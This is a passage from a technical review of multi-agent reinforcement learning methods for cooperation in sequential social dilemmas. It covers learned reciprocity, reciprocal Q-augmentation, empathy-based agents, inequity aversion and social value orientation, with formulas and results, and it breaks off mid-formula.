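In the methods described so far, a designer defines cooperation in advance. An agent could instead learn from experience which of another player's actions help or hurt it, and respond in kind. *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Eccles, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) introduces agents that do this, to avoid several limits of amTFT and CCC, which switch between two fixed ways of playing and handle only two players.

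### Innovators and imitators

Eccles and colleagues had two kinds of agent learn together in the same game. "Innovators" are ordinary selfish learners that maximise their own reward. "Imitators" receive the game's reward plus an intrinsic reward for being as nice as the innovator. An imitator earns the intrinsic reward by matching the effect of the innovator's moves on other players, and it doesn't have to copy the moves themselves.

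The innovator has a selfish reason to behave well, because the imitators soon match any selfishness and everyone then earns less, including the innovator.

The researchers based the imitators on Axelrod's four properties. Imitators must not start out antisocial, or the innovator may never discover that cooperation pays. They must respond within the same episode, so the innovator can connect the response to its own behavior. They must return harm, and their memory of harm must fade.

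The intrinsic reward at each step is

r_int = −(N_imitator − N_innovator)²

where N is an agent's recent niceness. The reward is highest, at zero, when the two scores are equal. An imitator loses as much by being nicer than the innovator as by being nastier by the same amount, so nothing in this formula favours kindness in general. If the innovator behaves badly, the imitator avoids the penalty by behaving equally badly. When there are several imitators, each compares itself with the innovator separately.

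### Scoring an action

The niceness of an action is the change it makes to someone else's expected reward:

n(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here s and a are the innovator's state and action, but Q and V both estimate the imitator's future reward. V is the reward the imitator can expect when the innovator is in state s, and Q is the reward it can expect once the innovator has chosen action a. If the imitator's expected reward falls from 5 points to 4 when the innovator steps towards one of the imitator's coins, that step has a niceness of −1.

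A neural network called the niceness network learns both estimates from the innovator's behaviour and the imitator's own rewards. The imitator therefore needs to see the innovator's states and actions, but not its rewards. Eccles and colleagues think this is reasonable because there is evidence that the human brain automatically infers other people's states and actions.

An agent's overall niceness is a sum over its actions so far, in which older actions count for less:

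N = Σᵢ γ^(t−i) n(sᵢ, aᵢ)

In this formula, γ sets how quickly the imitator's memory of past actions fades. A high value makes it respond to a harmful act for a long time, while a low value makes the response short but also weak. The researchers used 0.95 in every game, which halves the weight of an action after about 14 steps and reduces it to 8% after 50. Episodes in Cleanup and Harvest last 1,000 steps, so an imitator's memory covers only a small part of an episode.

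Suppose an innovator takes one of the imitator's coins, an act with a niceness of −0.35, when both agents' scores are zero. The imitator's penalty is then 0.35², or about 0.12. If the imitator does nothing for 14 steps, the innovator's score fades to −0.17 and the penalty drops to 0.03. The imitator could remove the penalty sooner by taking one of the innovator's coins.

To compare the two scores, the imitator also has to rate its own actions, but it cannot observe how they affect the innovator's reward. It therefore feeds its own state and action into the network that learned how the innovator's actions affect the imitator, and uses the output as an estimate of how its own actions affect the innovator.

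Eccles and colleagues say their method requires the two players to be interchangeable, with the same states and actions, the same observation of a given state, and the same payoffs, so it does not apply to asymmetric games. In Coins, they had to swap the two colours in what the innovator sees so that a coin of one's own colour looks the same to both players.

### Why imitators also copy the innovator's moves

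The niceness network learns only from the innovator's behaviour. If the imitator does something the innovator almost never does, the network has little basis for scoring it, and the imitator may be matching a meaningless number.

Eccles and colleagues therefore added a second term to the imitator's training. The imitator estimates the innovator's policy and pays a cost for departing from it:

L = c × D_KL(π_imitator, π_innovator)

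D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another, and c sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty is high when the imitator favours actions that the innovator is very unlikely to take, which are the actions the network cannot score accurately.

Copying the innovator's policy is not enough to produce cooperation. In Cleanup, imitators with only this copying term did no better than selfish agents. An imitator can grow to resemble the innovator over many episodes without changing its behaviour within an episode in response to the innovator's actions. The innovator then has no incentive to behave better.

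When the researchers kept the niceness reward and removed the copying term, some but not all runs solved the dilemma. They suggest that niceness alone often works because some actions, such as driving without a catalytic converter, harm other people no matter who does them or under what circumstances.

### Learned and hand-coded niceness

An agent that fails to return a kind act may not have learned to reciprocate, or it may have misjudged which acts are kind. To separate the two problems, Eccles and colleagues built a second kind of imitator that uses a hand-written niceness score for each game.

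| Game | What raises or lowers the hand-coded score |
|---|---|
| Coins | −1 for taking a coin that costs the other player points |
| Cleanup | +1 for an action that removes waste |
| Harvest | For each apple eaten, the number of apples within two squares of it, up to 3 |

Hand-coded scores remove the risk of misjudging an action, but a designer has to know what counts as kind in each new game. The researchers note that Harvest has no clear measure of this, so they used an approximation based on how quickly apples regrow.

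In the Coins game, pairs of one innovator and one imitator earned more in total than pairs of selfish agents, and a larger share of the coins went to the player of the matching colour. Both results held for both kinds of imitator. The niceness network also learned sensible scores, averaging −0.35 for taking the other player's coin, −0.004 for taking one's own and 0.007 for picking up nothing over 100 episodes. It also gave negative scores to moves that brought the innovator closer to the imitator's coins. This probably helps to explain why taking the other player's coin scores only −0.35 when the victim loses 2 points, since the scores for earlier moves already include some of the expected loss.

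Neither kind of imitator cooperated as well as amTFT, which solves Coins almost perfectly. Eccles and colleagues based this judgement on amTFT's published results, and gave no numerical comparison because they had rebuilt the game. They attributed the difference to how easily a partner can tell that it is being punished. amTFT makes this obvious by switching between two very different policies, while an imitator changes its behaviour gradually.

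In Cleanup, one innovator played with four imitators. The group earned far more and cleaned far more waste than five selfish agents, and the learned score worked almost as well as the hand-coded one. In a typical episode, the innovator periodically went to the river to clean, several imitators followed, and everyone then ate the apples that grew. The players shared the cleaning fairly equally.

**Harvest.** All the groups first became better at picking apples and began to strip the map. Selfish agents kept doing this, and on average collected their apples a tenth of the way through the episode, compared with halfway for perfectly even picking. Groups with imitators recovered and learned to pick more sustainably. The hand-coded imitators recovered sooner and did better than the learned version, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of learning the score, because the researchers tuned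 the weight on the intrinsic reward separately for each version (3.0 for hand-coded, 0.1 for learned).

To check that the imitators were responding to the innovator, Eccles and colleagues trained another network to predict every agent's next action in recorded games of Cleanup. They then measured how much the network relied on each agent's behaviour to predict another's.

| Group | Innovator's influence on imitators | Imitators' influence on the innovator | Imitators' influence on each other |
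|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-coded imitators | 0.97 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Learned imitators | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.22 |

Selfish agents scored 0.27 for their influence on one another. The hand-coded imitators clearly follow the innovator. The evidence that the learned imitators do so is weaker, because the innovator's influence on them, 0.35, is only slightly above the selfish baseline and the researchers do not report the uncertainty in these figures. That influence is still the largest of the three within the group, as expected if the imitators are reciprocating.

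The innovators did not become lastingly cooperative. Cleaning and total reward quickly fell when the researchers filled the game with copies of an innovator trained with four imitators and let the copies continue learning. The innovator had cleaned because the imitators made cleaning worthwhile.

### The trouble with measuring kindness against habit

Niceness is defined as Q minus V, where V is the average of Q over the actions the innovator usually takes in that state. Niceness therefore averages to zero over the innovator's own choices, however the innovator behaves. An action scores as unkind only if it is worse for the imitator than what the innovator normally does. If an innovator takes the imitator's coin every time it gets the chance, V already includes the loss, so taking the coin scores about zero.

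*Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (Zhou, Hong and Kao, 2024) introduces a successor to the niceness network, in which agents called Reciprocators use a similar difference to measure how much each player's action changes the other's expected reward. A Reciprocator keeps a running balance, adding the effect of the other player's actions on itself and subtracting the effect of its own actions on the other player. At each step it receives an intrinsic reward equal to the balance multiplied by the effect of its latest action on the other player.

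Suppose the balance is 0.5, meaning the other player has done the agent 0.5 points' worth of good. An action that raises the other player's expected reward by 0.4 then earns the agent a bonus of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 and lowers the balance to 0.1. If the balance is −0.5, an action that lowers the other player's expected reward by 0.4 earns the same bonus. Because each response moves the balance toward zero, the agent does not reward or punish forever.

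Zhou and colleagues found that a Reciprocator's rate of cooperation rose and fell when it played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against a naive learner. The Reciprocator first learned to play something like tit-for-tat. As the naive learner became predictable, its actions stopped differing from its usual behaviour, so their measured influence fell towards zero and the reciprocal reward faded. The Reciprocator then began to exploit its partner, which provoked the partner into defecting more. This made the partner less predictable and brought the reciprocal reward back.

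Zhou and colleagues slow this process by training the baseline on many past episodes, so a partner cannot shift it quickly by changing its behaviour.

Despite the cycles, Reciprocators did well on average. In the version of the game that Foerster and colleagues used, mutual cooperation is worth −1 and pairs of naive learners end up close to −2. A naive learner paired with a Reciprocator averaged −1.06, and the Reciprocator averaged −1.03. In Coins, two Reciprocators learned to take mainly their own coins.

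Success in Coins is weaker evidence of reciprocity than it may seem. Zhou and colleagues cite later research which found that the current position in Coins often reveals enough about past actions for an agent without memory to influence another's learning. They lacked the computing power to test Reciprocators on games designed to need a longer memory.

### Reciprocal Q-augmentation

Eccles and colleagues suggested combining a learned measure of kindness with the clear switching of amTFT. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, an October 2026 preprint by Francesco Morri and colleagues, comes close to this. Its method, RQA, trains a cooperative policy and a punishing policy at the same time, using only the agent's own reward.

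The agent first learns to predict the other player. A recurrent network condenses the other player's past behaviour into a short summary. A second network takes this summary, the state and an action the agent is considering, and gives the probability of each action the other player might take. Morri and colleagues call this prediction a conjecture, a term from game theory for a belief about how someone will respond. But both players move at the same time, so the other player cannot respond to the action within the same step, and the network can only learn that certain actions tend to occur together.

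The agent then scores its action as follows:

Q_cooperate = Q(s, own action, other's action) + α × Q(s, predicted action, own action)

Q_punish = Q(s, own action, other's action) − α × Q(s, predicted action, own action)

The last term uses the same Q-function with the two players' actions swapped, so it estimates what the agent would earn if each player did what the other is doing. The cooperative policy is trained to increase this estimate and the punishing policy to reduce it. The weight on this term, α, can differ between the two policies.

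Morri and colleagues use a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 4 for exploiting, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for being exploited. If we look at one round on its own and set α to 1, the scores are:

| Predicted move | Own move | Own payoff | Payoff with moves exchanged | Cooperative score | Punishing score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 3 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
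| Cooperate | Defect | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 0 | 4 | 4 | −4 |
| Defect | Defect | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Whatever the other player does, cooperating gets the higher cooperative score and defecting gets the higher punishing score, so neither policy reciprocates by itself. In this example, the cooperative score is 4 for cooperating with a defector and 2 for defecting against one, so the cooperative policy keeps cooperating even when it is exploited.

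The rule for switching between the policies makes the agent reciprocate. At each step, the agent compares the value it received from the other's actual move with the value it would have expected if the other had followed the agent's own cooperative policy. It keeps a running total of these shortfalls, never letting the total drop below zero, and this total triggers punishment in place of amTFT's debits.

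RQA counts what the agent lost, whereas amTFT counts what the partner gained. In the game above, a defection against a cooperator would therefore count as 3 points under RQA and 1 point under amTFT. RQA would also punish a partner who did harm without gaining by it. The niceness network compares a partner with the partner's own usual behavior, while RQA uses the agent's standard for a good partner, so a player who always defects keeps adding to RQA's total instead of coming to seem normal.

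### How reciprocal Q-augmentation performed

Morri and colleagues first let RQA agents play with copies of themselves, using only the cooperative policy. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, Stag Hunt and Traveler's Dilemma, the agents reached the highest possible combined reward and stayed there. In the Traveler's Dilemma, each player names a number from 2 to 10. Both receive the lower number, with a bonus of 2 for the player who named it and a penalty of 2 for the other, so each is tempted to undercut the other. The standard algorithms in the comparison did worse, including QMIX, which trains on the players' combined reward.

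A selfish learner exploited the always-cooperative RQA agent. The selfish learner used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common learning algorithm that had produced mutual defection when paired with itself. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the RQA agent earned 0.7 and its opponent 3.7, close to the 0 and 4 of complete exploitation. The RQA agent also earned less than its opponent in the Traveler's Dilemma, with 4.9 against 8.5.

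With switching, the results changed. The researchers tried two versions. In one, they trained the RQA agent's policies beforehand and froze them, and only the PPO agent went on learning. In the other, both agents learned at once. The figures are the two players' joint rewards:

| Game | Best possible | Two PPO agents | PPO with frozen RQA | PPO with learning RQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 6 | 2 | 5.99 | 5.99 |
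| Stag Hunt | 8 | 4 | 8.00 | 7.98 |
| Traveler's Dilemma | 20 | 14 | 19.3 | 16.8 |

A joint reward of 5.99 in the Prisoner's Dilemma means both agents cooperated almost all the time, because every other outcome gives the pair 4 points or fewer. The last column is the most useful because the RQA agent had no advance training in those runs and learned alongside its opponent. The gain in the Traveler's Dilemma is less certain because the error margins are ±2.9 for the learning version and ±4 for two PPO agents.

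Switching helped less in CleanUp-Lite, a two-player version of Cleanup on a four-by-five grid. Instead of fining each other, players can zap a rival out of action for five rounds. Two PPO agents earned a total of 14 ± 5. The total was 18 ± 5 when a PPO agent played with an always-cooperative RQA agent and 16 ± 2 when it played with a switching one. These are averages over five runs, and the ranges overlap too much to show which partner is best.

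The switching agent attempted about 60,000 zaps during training, compared with 11,000 when two cooperative RQA agents played together. The PPO agent cleaned somewhat more waste with the switching agent than with the cooperative one (189 ± 22 against 160 ± 90). Morri and colleagues conclude that punishment is of limited use when the main difficulty is dividing up the work. A zapped player can't clean, so punishing a partner can leave both players with fewer apples.

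All of these games have two players who see the whole state. With more players, an agent would have to work out who caused a loss and find a way to punish only that player, which Morri and colleagues leave for future research. Their claim that the agent needs no access to its partner's policy also needs some qualification, because their formula for updating the RQA agent's policy averages over the partner's action probabilities, which they treat elsewhere as unknown.

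### Judging someone else's position by one's own values

An agent that reciprocates has to know how others' actions affect it and how its actions affect them. Its own reward is the right measure of how others affect it. Its effect on another player is harder to estimate, because the relevant reward belongs to that player.

Zhou and colleagues avoid the problem by letting Reciprocators see everyone's rewards. The agents in *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (Kong, Huang and colleagues, 2024) instead estimate how much each co-player's action raised their own expected reward, compared with the other actions the co-player could have taken, and then give that co-player a share of their reward. The agent does not have to guess what an apple or a clean river is worth to its co-player, because it gives reward directly. This works only in games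 that let agents transfer reward.

The niceness network and RQA instead assume that what is good for the agent would be good for the other player in the same position. *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) used this idea earlier. Its agent infers another's goal by running its own policy from the other's position and finding the goal that best explains the other's moves.

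*Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman, 2019) uses a version of the golden rule, which assumes that others value what the agent values. The agent imagines changing places with another, scores the imagined state with its own Q-function, and chooses actions by a weighted average of that score and the score for its own position. It is kind whatever the other does, so it does not reciprocate. The assumption worked in two experiments where it should hold. In the first, a robot shares a room with a cat, and either can harm the other in a collision. The robot learns from its own collisions that they are bad, and so learns to avoid hurting the cat. In the second, a robot and a human collect batteries that are worth less to each of them the more they already have. Their rewards were most equal when the robot gave equal weight to both scores.

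In both cases the designers had given the two parties the same interests. Bussmann and colleagues point out that a robot may be rewarded for plugging itself into a wall, but a cat would not be. They expect physical harm to carry over between many kinds of agent, and rewards tied to a particular task or taste to carry over much less. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) defends a similar use of the agent's own Q-functions by arguing that agents in the same environment can expect similar results from interacting with it, even if their tasks differ. This argument is good for hazards such as a hole in the floor, but weak for rewards such as apples if only one of the agents eats them.

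The assumption can fail in Coins if the rules change slightly, so that the red player loses 2 points when the blue player takes a red coin, but the blue player loses nothing when the red player takes a blue one. A niceness network trained on the blue player's experience of having its coins taken would rate taking red coins as harmless too, so the blue player would keep harming the red player without detecting it.

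A constant difference between players' payoffs should not change the niceness score, because the score subtracts one expectation from another. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) describes a Prisoner's Dilemma in which one prisoner's earlier conviction adds five years to every sentence. That prisoner's best outcome, five years, is worse than the other's worst outcome, three years, so comparing the sentences directly is misleading, but the extra five years should cancel out of the niceness score. If one player's payoffs were instead ten times larger, the score would have the right sign but the wrong size, and an imitator that tried to match its partner's niceness would return too much or too little.

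Morri and colleagues tested unequal payoffs. They argue that payoffs can differ as long as the two players have the same actions and rank the outcomes in the same order. In their unequal Prisoner's Dilemma, one player keeps the payoffs of 4 for exploiting, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for being exploited, while the other player gets 9, 7, −2 and −4. RQA agents still reached the highest total payoff, as they did in unequal versions of Stag Hunt and the Traveler's Dilemma.

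These tests relax the requirement of equal payoffs, but they are fairly easy. If the first player judges by its own payoffs, it will think that a cooperator loses 3 points when exploited, from 3 down to 0. The real loss is 11 points, from 7 down to −4. The first player still makes the right decision, because mutual cooperation looks best under either player's payoffs and does give the highest total, 10. Keeping the payoffs in the same order doesn't guarantee this. If the second player got 12 instead of 9 for exploiting the first, the order would not change, but exploitation would now give the highest total, 12. RQA would still steer both players towards mutual cooperation, which many people would prefer as fairer, but the agents would be wrong about which outcome has the highest total.

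The tests were also limited to matrix games in which RQA agents played copies of themselves. The researchers did not try the switching rule with unequal payoffs, or unequal payoffs in CleanUp-Lite.

RQA has a separate problem in games with a map, because it exchanges the two players' actions but leaves the state as it is. In a matrix game there is little else to exchange. In CleanUp-Lite, however, one player may be in the orchard while the other is at the river. Picking up an apple is valuable to the player in the orchard, but the player at the river scores that action as though it were performed at the river, where there are no apples. Bussmann and colleagues also exchanged the players' positions, but they had to write the code for this by hand and let the robot know where the cat was even when the cat was out of sight. Morri and colleagues attribute the weaker results in CleanUp-Lite to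 the difficulty of coordinating. The unexchanged state may also have contributed, but their experiments can't separate the two explanations.

*EMOTE* (2023) trains a network to redraw the other agent's situation so that the learning agent, acting on its own values, would do what the other agent did. If the learner wants green pellets and the other agent keeps heading for pellets of another colour, the network learns to swap the pellets in the picture. The learner then scores the redrawn situation with its own Q-function. This allows for different goals, but matching the other agent's choices shows which action it prefers but not how strongly, and a reciprocator needs to know how much good or harm it has done. A clumsy partner's mistakes would also look like preferences.

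*Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, also from October 2026, uses the agent's reward function instead of its value function. Each agent learns from its own experience which events bring reward, then uses this to estimate the rewards of others from what it sees happening to them. A value estimate depends on how everyone will behave later, which is why Eccles and colleagues had to keep imitators close to the innovator's policy. An estimate of immediate reward does not. The approach is most direct when every agent has the same reward function and a view of the world centred on itself, much the same symmetry that the niceness network required in 2019.

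Bussmann and colleagues suggest letting the other agent signal when it has suffered a large loss, so that the learner can learn where its values mislead it. This could correct the errors described above among cooperative agents. In a social dilemma, though, a selfish agent would gain by exaggerating its losses, so the learner would need some way to tell whether the other agent was being honest.

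## Does a dislike of unequal rewards make agents cooperate?

An agent averse to inequity only has to compare how much each player has earned, not judge how kind their actions are. It loses some reward when it is ahead of the others, when it is behind them, or in both cases, and cooperating is one way to avoid the loss. In the first experiments, a penalty for being ahead produced cooperation in Cleanup and a penalty for being behind produced it in Harvest. A 2026 comparison reproduced the first result but not the second. It also found that agents rewarded directly for other players' gains produce more in total but share it less evenly.

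### The Fehr–Schmidt model

The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed the standard model of inequity aversion in 1999, and researchers have used it to explain why people in laboratory games share money and punish free riders. In a game with N players, player i's utility is

Uᵢ = rᵢ − [α / (N − 1)] Σⱼ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − [β / (N − 1)] Σⱼ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

The first term, rᵢ, is the player's own payoff. The second is disadvantageous inequity aversion, or envy. It is the sum of the differences between the player's payoff and each higher payoff, divided by the number of other players, N − 1, and multiplied by the weight α. The third, advantageous inequity aversion, or guilt, is the same calculation for players who earned less, with the weight β. Fehr and Schmidt argued that α is larger than β, meaning that people mind falling behind more than getting ahead. Hughes and colleagues describe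 the evidence for this as mixed.

The effect is easiest to see in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma with Axelrod's payoffs. Mutual cooperation (3 each) and mutual defection (1 each) reward both players equally, so their values don't change. Exploiting a cooperator is now worth 5 − 5β, which is less than 3 if β is above 0.4, so enough guilt removes greed as a reason to defect. Being exploited is worth −5α instead of 0, so envy gives players more reason to defect out of fear. A player with enough guilt therefore does best by cooperating with a cooperator and defecting against a defector. This turns the Prisoner's Dilemma into a Stag Hunt, in which mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both stable.

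### From payoffs to running totals

The formula assumes that everyone is paid at the same moment. In a Markov game, one player may eat an apple now and another ten steps later. If agents compared rewards step by step, each of them would briefly be the richest whenever it ate. Hughes and colleagues therefore compare running totals in which old rewards fade:

eᵢ(t) = γλ eᵢ(t − 1) + rᵢ(t)

Here γ is the discount factor and λ, also below 1, sets how quickly past rewards fade. The reward that the agent learns from at each step is then

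uᵢ(t) = rᵢ(t) − [α / (N − 1)] Σⱼ max(eⱼ(t) − eᵢ(t), 0) − [β / (N − 1)] Σⱼ max(eᵢ(t) − eⱼ(t), 0)

Hughes and colleagues misprint the last term, subtracting one of player j's totals from another, but Demir and colleagues print it correctly. Each agent sees every player's smoothed total at every step.

A search over the two weights gave the best results with an envy weight of α = 5 and a guilt weight of β = 0.05. If five players have smoothed totals of 4, 1, 1, 1 and 1, the leader is 3 ahead of each of the others, so its guilt penalty is 0.05 × (3 + 3 + 3 + 3) / 4 = 0.15. Each of the others is 3 behind the leader and level with the rest, so its envy penalty is 5 × 3 / 4 = 3.75. The paper's supplement swaps the symbols, using α for guilt and β for envy.

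A guilt weight of 0.05 can be enough to change an agent's behavior, even though the Prisoner's Dilemma above needed 0.4, because the smoothed total keeps counting each apple at later steps. Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018), in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, a follow-up with the same two games, let the totals fade by 2.5% a step and used a discount factor of 0.99. With those values, each apple adds 0.05 × 1 / (1 − 0.99 × 0.975), or about 1.4 points, of future guilt for a player who stays ahead of all the others, while the apple itself is worth 1 point. An agent far ahead of the group would therefore do better to stop eating.

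### Guilt in Cleanup, envy in Harvest

Hughes and colleagues mostly studied the two aversions separately, in groups of five, and compared them with ordinary A3C agents.

**Cleanup.** In groups of five guilty agents, two learned to clean large amounts of waste regularly, and the group earned a high collective return. This worked only if a large share of the group was guilty. Hughes and colleagues attribute the success to the directness of the signal, since an agent that is ahead can quickly reduce its penalty by cleaning, which makes more apples grow for the others. Envy didn't help, because an envious agent can fine a player who is eating too much, but the fine doesn't make cleaning more attractive.

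*Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* describes guilt as one of the first ways researchers found to get agents to cooperate in this game. In that 2025 paper, agents compare reputations instead of rewards. They lose reward mainly for having a worse reputation than their peers, and secondarily when their peers free-ride on their efforts.

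In Harvest, the results were reversed. Five guilty agents did slightly better than A3C agents on collective return, apples eaten and sustainability. Envious agents did much better, and a single envious agent among five was enough to make the group's harvest sustainable. Harvest requires agents to leave apples unpicked. Hughes and colleagues argue that guilt is a noisy guide to this because it depends on where the apples are, which changes quickly, whereas agents are fined when and where they overharvest.

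The example above shows why an envious agent would fine another player. If one of the four trailing players fines the leader, the leader's total falls from 4 to −46. The punisher loses 1 point, so its total falls from 1 to 0. It now trails the three bystanders by 1 each, and its envy penalty is 5 × 3 / 4 = 3.75, the same as before. It gains later, because the leader will need a long time to get ahead again. If the bystanders are envious too, their envy penalties fall at once without their losing any points, so punishing an overharvester is itself a small public good.

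Groups with envious agents also lost a huge amount of reward to fines, so their collective return greatly understates how many apples they ate. Hughes and colleagues compare this to laboratory experiments in which people spend heavily on punishing each other. The guilty agents in Cleanup did not have these losses.

The same team also checked whether the preferences make agents give or take apples in simple games modelled on laboratory experiments, and they did.

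### Bringing late consequences forward

Hughes and colleagues believe that inequity aversion works partly by changing the payoffs, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma example, and partly by giving agents an earlier signal of the harm they do, which they call an "early warning system". In Cleanup and Harvest, the damage from defecting comes too late for agents to learn from it easily, but inequality appears as soon as the defector starts to profit. At that point the guilty defector receives a penalty, and so does the envious cooperator, which gives the cooperator a reason to fine the defector soon after the offence.

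In a test of this idea, the intrinsic reward was delivered late. Guilt then no longer raised the collective return in Cleanup, and envy no longer raised the number of apples eaten in Harvest. An agent with perfect foresight would care little about a modest delay, so this is good evidence that these agents need a prompt signal. The result doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from the changed payoffs, because a learner that can't connect a late penalty to its cause can't respond to changed payoffs either.

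The supplement adds a theoretical argument, for large groups, about the short-term payoffs. Let c be what a cooperator earns in the short term, d what a defector earns, with d larger than c, and s the share of the group that cooperates. The group's average is d − (d − c)s. If a defector pays a guilt weight w on its lead over that average, its payoff becomes

d − w(d − c)s

This is lower than c only when the share of cooperators, s, exceeds 1/w, so w must be greater than 1. The reported weight of 0.05 would never be enough in a single step, but the repeated payments worked out above can raise the total cost past that threshold.

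Fines have the opposite pattern. In the supplement, both cooperators and defectors lose an amount proportional to the gap between the group's average and a cooperator's payoff, which is (d − c)(1 − s), and defectors lose at a higher rate. If the two rates are k_D and k_C, cooperating is the better choice when (k_D − k_C)(1 − s) > 1, which is easiest to satisfy when few players cooperate. Guilt can therefore sustain cooperation when many players already cooperate, and fines can start it when few do. Hughes and colleagues connect this with what agents learn first. In Cleanup, several agents cooperate early on because nobody eats until somebody cleans, while in Harvest agents first learn to strip the map.

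The argument about fines assumes that they fall mostly on defectors. Hughes and colleagues expect this because staying away from the punisher may itself be a cooperative act in Harvest, and because punishers avoid hitting each other for fear of retaliation. Both reasons are plausible, but neither follows from the model.

The paper lists three limits of the method. Guilty agents are easy to exploit, so cooperation appears in Cleanup only when nearly all the agents are guilty. The agents judge by outcomes rather than predictions, which Peysakhovich and Lerer had shown to be a problem for conditional cooperators when luck plays a large part. The designer also has to choose how many agents of each type to include, which is harder when the game treats players differently.

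### Rewarding agents for other players' gains

Inequity aversion is an odd motive for cooperation because it is fully satisfied when everybody earns nothing, and an envious agent can satisfy it by making others poorer. A simpler preference rewards an agent for what others earn. The usual method, which *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) calls "altruism", gives each agent a mixture of its own reward and the group's average. An agent that harms the group then lowers its own reward, but it still benefits from what it earns itself.

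Peysakhovich and Lerer proposed such a prosocial reward in 2017, separately from their conditional cooperators, and studied it in the Stag Hunt. According to *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (Wei, Ogura and colleagues, 2022), they proved that it makes learners more likely to reach the good equilibrium in both matrix and Markov versions of the game.

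The arithmetic for a matrix game shows why. Take the Stag Hunt with 4 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, 3 for defecting on a cooperator and 0 for the cooperator. Give the other player's payoff a weight w and one's own payoff 1 − w. Letting down a cooperator is then worth 3 − 3w, and being let down is worth 3w. If the partner cooperates with probability p, cooperating is the better choice when

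p > (1 − 3w) / 2

A selfish player does better by cooperating only if its partner cooperates more than half the time. At w = 0.2 this threshold falls to 20%, and when w is above one third the player cooperates whatever its partner does. Learning agents start out behaving more or less at random, so a lower threshold makes them far more likely to drift towards cooperation.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma with Axelrod's payoffs, a prosocial reward that puts a weight w above 0.4 on the partner's payoff makes cooperation the best choice whatever the partner does. Even being exploited is then worth 5w, which is more than the 1 from mutual defection. Much like the agents trained on summed rewards in Coins, such an agent can be exploited forever by a selfish partner. Guilt and envy together, by contrast, produce an agent that cooperates only with cooperators.

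Social value orientation, or SVO, comes from social psychology, where it describes how people like to divide resources between themselves and others. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, turned it into an intrinsic reward by measuring an angle:

θ = arctan(average reward of the others / own reward)

An angle of 0° means that the agent has everything, 45° that it has as much as the others on average, and 90° that the others have everything. Each agent has a target angle, and its reward is

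U = r − w × |target angle − θ|

In the earlier example with smoothed totals of 4, 1, 1, 1 and 1, the leader's angle is arctan(1/4), or 14°. Each of the others sees an average of 1.75 against its own 1, an angle of 60°. If all five aim for 45°, the leader and the other four all receive a penalty, as in the Fehr–Schmidt model. The angle depends only on the ratio of the rewards, not their size, so when the others have eaten no apples, a player who has eaten one is as far from its target as a player who has eaten a hundred.

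McKee and colleagues wanted to know whether a population with varied preferences does better than a uniform one. They trained populations of 30 agents, drawing five at a time to play Cleanup or HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest in which apples grow in separate patches that die when the last apple goes. In uniform populations every agent had the same target. In mixed ones the researchers drew targets from a bell curve with a standard deviation between 5.6° and 11.3°. These are some of the average collective returns, with standard deviations in brackets:

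| Population | HarvestPatch | Cleanup |
|---|---|---|
| All 0° (selfish) | 588 (102) | −10 (12) |
| All 45° (equality) | 666 (52) | 1 (2) |
| All 90° (altruistic) | 1,553 (248) | 564 (235) |
| Mixed, average 45° | 764 (236) | 6 (7) |
| Mixed, average 60° | 861 (122) | 319 (335) |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 (233) | 1,939 (561) |

The best population in Cleanup was mixed, and the best in HarvestPatch was uniformly altruistic. McKee and colleagues did not train a uniform population at 75°, so the large difference in Cleanup between 1,939 and 564 could come from the variety or from the lower average angle. The table includes both kinds of population at the same average only at 45°, where neither learned to clean and the difference in HarvestPatch is within the spread of the results. McKee and colleagues also tuned the weight w on uniform altruistic populations, which if anything favoured uniform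 populations.

Uniform altruists also had fairly high collective returns, but most of the reward went to a small part of the population. McKee and colleagues describe a related failure in uniform populations that share rewards, where a few agents do all the prosocial work regardless of whom they are playing with, and the others never learn to do it.

The result in the 45° row is hard to reconcile with the earlier ones, because agents that aimed for equality earned almost nothing in Cleanup, where guilty agents had succeeded. The insensitivity to size may be part of the reason, since the first apple an agent eats puts it at maximum distance from its target. Whatever the cause, a preference for equal rewards doesn't reliably lead agents to produce rewards.

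Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, extended the idea to games with other incentive structures. They found that mixed preferences also produce usefully different policies in these games, and that an agent trained to respond to this variety does better with unfamiliar partners in some situations.

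### Combining altruism with fairness

Wei and colleagues reasoned that if altruism gets agents to contribute and fairness gets them to share the work, an agent should have both. (Their paper appeared at a 2022 conference and went online as a preprint in July 2026.) They used a formula that economists call a constant-elasticity utility function. For two players it is

u = [ a × own^ρ + (1 − a) × other's^ρ ]^(1/ρ)

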